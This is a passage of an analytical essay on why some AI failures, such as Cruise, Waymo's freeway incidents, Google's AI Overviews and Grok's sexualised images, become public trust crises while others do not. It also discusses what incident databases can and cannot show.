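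The most striking evidence comes from the midterm elections, in which voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A vote is a firmer commitment than a survey answer, but these votes were about data centres, not trust in AI. A person can object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still use a chatbot. Opponents are also likely to have already organised in places that hold such votes. Pandey notes that two prominent incumbents linked to data centres, a senator from Ohio and the governor of Texas, lost their seats, but voters had many other reasons to choose between candidates.

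The financial and leadership crises have even less to do with AI failures. AI companies can lose market value because investors doubt that the industry's spending will pay off, and people may reasonably think worse of an industry whose leaders behave badly, but both can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

Pew's latest survey cannot show whether the safety failures lowered public trust, because it ended on 28 June. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September. The survey does show that half the country had already been worried about AI for three years before any of this came out. "Collapse" may be a fair word for what happened to the industry's political standing that autumn, but no one has yet measured a comparable fall in public trust.

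Asking Pew's question again would show whether concern had risen since June, but not why, because job losses and data centres were in the news during the same months. Asking about individual companies would reveal more. If trust in OpenAI fell much further than trust in rivals that had disclosed no comparable breach, the breach would be a likely cause. An equal fall across all of them could mean that OpenAI's failures had also damaged trust in its competitors, or that people were reacting to jobs, electricity bills and scandal.

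## Why some failures become crises and others do not

Most AI failures never become trust crises, and the four usual causes are poor predictors of which ones do. For example, companies that tested too narrowly have sometimes faced only about a week of ridicule. Consequences have usually been heavier where an authority already had the legal power to act and outsiders held evidence that the company couldn't control. This pattern is a hypothesis drawn from a small number of famous cases.

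### Why crises alone cannot identify their causes

Studying only crises introduces selection on the outcome, a problem the incident databases share. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 AI systems cause a trust crisis. Investigators who study only those 50 find weak human oversight in 40, or 80%. That figure alone is misleading, because 665 of the other 950 systems, or 70%, also have weak oversight.

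- Of the 705 systems with weak oversight, 40 caused a crisis (5.7%).
- Of the 295 systems with good oversight, 10 caused a crisis (3.4%).

Weak oversight is associated with a higher risk of crisis here, but it is a poor predictor of which system will cause the next one. A regulator who banned every system with weak oversight would stop 40 that would have caused a crisis, but would also ban 665 that would not have.

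If instead only 20% of the other 950 systems had weak oversight, the risk of a crisis would be 17.4% with weak oversight (40 of 230 systems) and 1.3% without it (10 of 770). The investigators' files on the 50 crises would be the same as before.

Nobody has such figures for real AI systems. The next best method is to compare failures that were alike in most ways but ended differently. This can also mislead, because researchers hear only about failures that attract attention. If a failure makes the news only when it injures someone or exposes a lie, every reported failure without an injury will involve a lie. Injuries and lies will then seem connected even if they are unrelated.

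### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In October 2023, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company concealed the dragging. The service never recovered. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, but Waymo's cars kept running on city streets.

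The DMV said that three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then paused freeway trips across the country, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*

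On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times. Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

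The most obvious difference between the two companies' failures is severity. Cruise's car seriously injured a woman, while Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo also had a longer record. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own routes. The figure is also weak evidence about deaths, because at the average American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. A good overall record also doesn't show that the cars can handle a closed freeway.

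Waymo looks more candid than Cruise, but its honesty has hardly been tested. Police witnessed at least one of the incidents, and the recalls came after the ban. Waymo had also already recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The November pause was its second of the year. The earlier repair evidently did not work, which would have made a damaging story if someone had died.

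The DMV could also limit its ban to the roads where Waymo's cars had failed. Cruise's car had failed on an ordinary city street, so the DMV could not limit a ban in the same way. By 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, and a complete ban would have angered many passengers.

By a strict definition, Waymo's freeway service suffered a trust crisis, since an authority intervened and the company withdrew the service, but Waymo as a whole did not. YouGov found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. Waymo and Cruise differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most, and Cruise's owner also had financial reasons to close it.

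### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for users across the United States. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old Reddit joke and the rock advice from the satirical site *The Onion*.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that some answers had been odd or wrong and that some of the circulating screenshots were fake. She said Google had limited the use of satire and forum posts. She also reported that fewer than one in seven million queries with an overview had produced content that broke Google's policies. This figure doesn't measure how often the overviews were wrong, because an answer can be false without breaking a content policy.

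Google kept AI Overviews and expanded the feature to more than 100 countries in October 2024. By May 2025 it had over 1.5 billion monthly users. That figure is weak evidence of trust, because the summaries appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

The absurdity of the answers may have protected Google. The mistakes that people found funniest were probably among the least dangerous, since hardly anyone will eat a rock because of a search result. A slightly wrong dose of medicine is harder to notice because it looks like any other answer.

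Three months earlier, Google had temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Those pictures also injured nobody and attracted mockery, so neither severity nor publicity explains why Google withdrew that feature and kept the other. One possible explanation is that critics saw the pictures as a breach of integrity, because they took them as proof of Google's political values, but saw the glue advice as only incompetence.

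Google may also have withdrawn its chatbot's new image feature but kept AI Overviews because it could easily do without the images, while AI Overviews were central to its competition with ChatGPT. Microsoft could likewise abandon Tay without losing much, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version of GPT-4o. If this is the main reason, a product's withdrawal may be better evidence of its value to the company than of the public's loss of confidence.

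### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a faulty update. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

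The next failure had much larger consequences. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the chatbot posted the results. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a research group, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images in posts from 25 December to 1 January. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites another analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

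Authorities in several countries responded within weeks:

- In the UK, the online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.
- In the United States, California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing the images, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties demanded further action.
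- The EU opened its own case on 26 January, announced in European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It covers whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok.
- In France, police searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk did not appear for questioning in April, and investigating judges took over the case in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

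By early December 2026, none of the British, EU or French investigations had produced a final decision. Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the images on 23 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia alleges that X, xAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, misled users about Grok's safeguards, and it wants up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).

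X said in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Complex reported that Reuters then found the chatbot would still generate sexualised images in private. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual images of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX blames users, saying they broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, as Bearing Drift reported in *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). That defence is hard to reconcile with the first weeks of the scandal, when users needed only a photograph and a short request to generate such images.

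Vergnolle attributes the failure to weak preparation. None of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is a small team for a chatbot with tens of millions of users, but it doesn't prove negligence, since other staff may also have worked on safety.

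Grok's two failures are useful to compare because both were public and involved the same company, leader and chatbot. The images had identifiable victims, many of them children, while the July posts mostly attacked groups. The law was also clearer for the images. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, so authorities did not have to argue about whether the content was acceptable. Antisemitic speech is mostly legal in the United States, but Holocaust denial is a crime in France. *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reports that the Paris investigation covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as the images. Authorities seem to have acted where they already had a law to enforce.

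### The main cases compared

In the table, "Yes" means an official body, an internal document or the company's own account supports the cause. A question mark means the cause is likely, alleged or disputed, and a dash means there is no good evidence of it.

| Case | Narrow testing | Undisclosed limits | Inflated claims | Weak oversight | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | ? | – | ? | ? | Withdrawn within a day |
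| Uber crash, Tempe | ? | – | – | Yes | Tests suspended; fear of driverless cars rose |
| Robodebt | – | Yes | – | Yes | Royal commission; cost above A$2.4 billion |
| Dutch childcare benefits | – | – | – | Yes | Parliamentary inquiry; government resigned |
| UK police face search | ? | Yes | – | ? | Review requested; new software bought |
| Tesla Autopilot | – | ? | Yes | Yes | $243 million verdict, under appeal; name dropped |
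| Air Canada's chatbot | ? | – | – | – | C$812 for one customer |
| Cruise | ? | – | – | – | Permits suspended; service closed |
| Gemini's pictures | ? | – | – | – | Feature suspended |
| AI Overviews | ? | – | – | – | Mockery; feature expanded |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | ? | – | ? | Withdrawn within days; use kept growing |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | ? | ? | – | ? | Lawsuits; use kept growing |
| Grok's images | ? | – | ? | ? | Official investigations; no final decision |
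| Waymo on freeways | ? | – | – | – | Freeway ban and recalls; city service continued |

Much of the evidence of weak oversight comes from investigations that followed serious consequences, so the table may overstate how well weak oversight predicts a crisis. It looks like the best predictor because all four cases marked "Yes" in that column had serious consequences and the mildest cases have dashes, but a dash may mean that nobody investigated. Investigators learned how Uber supervised its operator because a woman had died, and a royal commission obtained Robodebt's documents because the scheme was already a scandal. Nobody with similar powers has examined how Google reviewed AI Overviews before launch.

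Narrow testing is at least suspected in most of the cases, severe or mild, so it does little to separate them.

Cruise did itself the most damage by hiding what had happened after its car failed. None of the four causes covers that concealment, which cannot have caused the crash. The conditions that produce a failure may differ from those that turn it into a crisis, so a company that fixes only the former may still be badly prepared.

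### Victims and children

Identifiable victims can sue, testify and talk to reporters. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images that users had made of her with Grok. Some depicted her as a 14-year-old, according to Complex. By contrast, police and crime commissioners in England and Wales did not know of anyone the biased face search software had harmed, and police kept using it.

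Whether a failure has identifiable victims explains its legal consequences better than it explains lost trust or use. Adam Raine's parents and many others have sued OpenAI, but use of ChatGPT kept growing. The chatbot Tay and Gemini's pictures injured no one, yet their makers withdrew them within days or weeks.

Harm to children does not guarantee a public reckoning. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had still published no findings. The organisation that used the targeting system also controls most of the evidence, and the victims' families live in an enemy country. Such harm probably has the most effect on the public response when somebody has both the evidence and the power to act on it.

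### Warnings, denial and discovery

Many of the worst cases involved ignored warnings. Officials running Robodebt and those at the Dutch tax authority had legal advice against what they were doing, and Uber had caught operators using their phones. But Waymo also had a warning from its earlier recall, and Microsoft could have learned from Coca-Cola's bot. In hindsight, almost any failure seems to have had a warning. Warnings may matter more as evidence during a crisis than as a cause of it, because an old email can make an apparent mistake look like indifference.

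Denial has had very different consequences. Cruise's silence contributed to the loss of its permits, while Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot and had to pay C$812. In trust-repair experiments, denial did the most harm when later evidence proved the accused guilty. Air Canada's denial was no more convincing than Cruise's, but the public had little reason to care about a customer's lost discount.

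A company has less control over a failure that outsiders discover. Grok posted its images on a public social network, where researchers could count them within days. If it had produced them only in private chats, the scale might have stayed unknown for months. The DMV learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian. But public exposure alone is not enough to cause a crisis. Anyone could see AI Overviews recommending glue, and Google had little to hide.

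### The political moment

Politics clearly affected some of the outcomes. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt began only after the government changed, and the Dutch cabinet resigned two months before an election that was already due. Gemini's pictures appeared during a fierce American argument about "woke" companies. But every failure happens amid some political events, so a commentator can always find one that seems to explain the outcome.

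Grok is a better test because the same images reached many countries at once. Regulators and prosecutors in Britain, France, the EU and American states run by both parties all acted within the same few weeks. Political conditions are unlikely to have been favourable in all these places at once, so the content itself was probably the main reason they acted. Politics may matter more for how the cases end. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to scale back enforcement of its digital rules. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, which suggests that passing another law was easier than finishing the case against X.

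### How organisations respond

A company can choose how to respond to a failure, even though it cannot change who the victims were or when an election falls. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to the incidents recorded in 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They used a language model to read one news article for each entry, list what anyone had done in response, and sort the responses into categories. The articles mentioned no response for 2,803 entries, and 6,893 entries received a classification.

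Four of the eight categories came from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks. They cover governance, technical safeguards, operations such as testing and investigation, and transparency. The researchers added the other four because the original list left out much of what people do after a failure.

| Added category | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawsuits, official investigations, fines | 33.5–44.6% |
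| Corrective or restrictive action | Disabling a feature, pausing a service | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market measures | Compensation, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |

*Each range covers the three databases. An entry can appear in several categories.*

Denial accounts for surprisingly few entries, 288 in total, but its true share is almost certainly higher. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that journalists seldom report a company's silence. They also count a company's defence in court as part of the lawsuit, not as denial, so OpenAI's answer to the Raine family would probably not qualify. And because they generally used the first article linked to an incident, they would miss any later denial or repair.

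The figure for corrective action also leaves out unannounced repairs, but it includes promised repairs as well as completed ones. The technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after finding many errors, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Some labels are also plainly wrong. One entry about false statements by ChatGPT was labeled as having corrective action because its article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product.

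The sorting was fairly consistent. Two people classified 300 entries without seeing the model's answers, and its answers matched each person's more closely than the two people's answers matched each other.

A company can also fix a problem while denying that it did anything wrong. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data after a breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and fixed several of the problems, but maintained that it had complied with the law. The authority was satisfied enough to let ChatGPT return that spring, but the return does not show whether users came back because of the repairs, the authority's intervention or convenience.

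Popchanovska and colleagues do not claim to know which responses work, and their data could not show it, because they did not measure anyone's trust before or after an incident or follow the incidents over time. Even with such measurements, comparing trust after different responses would mislead, because organisations tend to take the strongest action after the worst failures. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker to begin with. To find out whether withdrawing a product restores trust, researchers would need to compare failures of similar severity in which some companies withdrew the product and others did not, and ask the same people several times how much they trust those companies.
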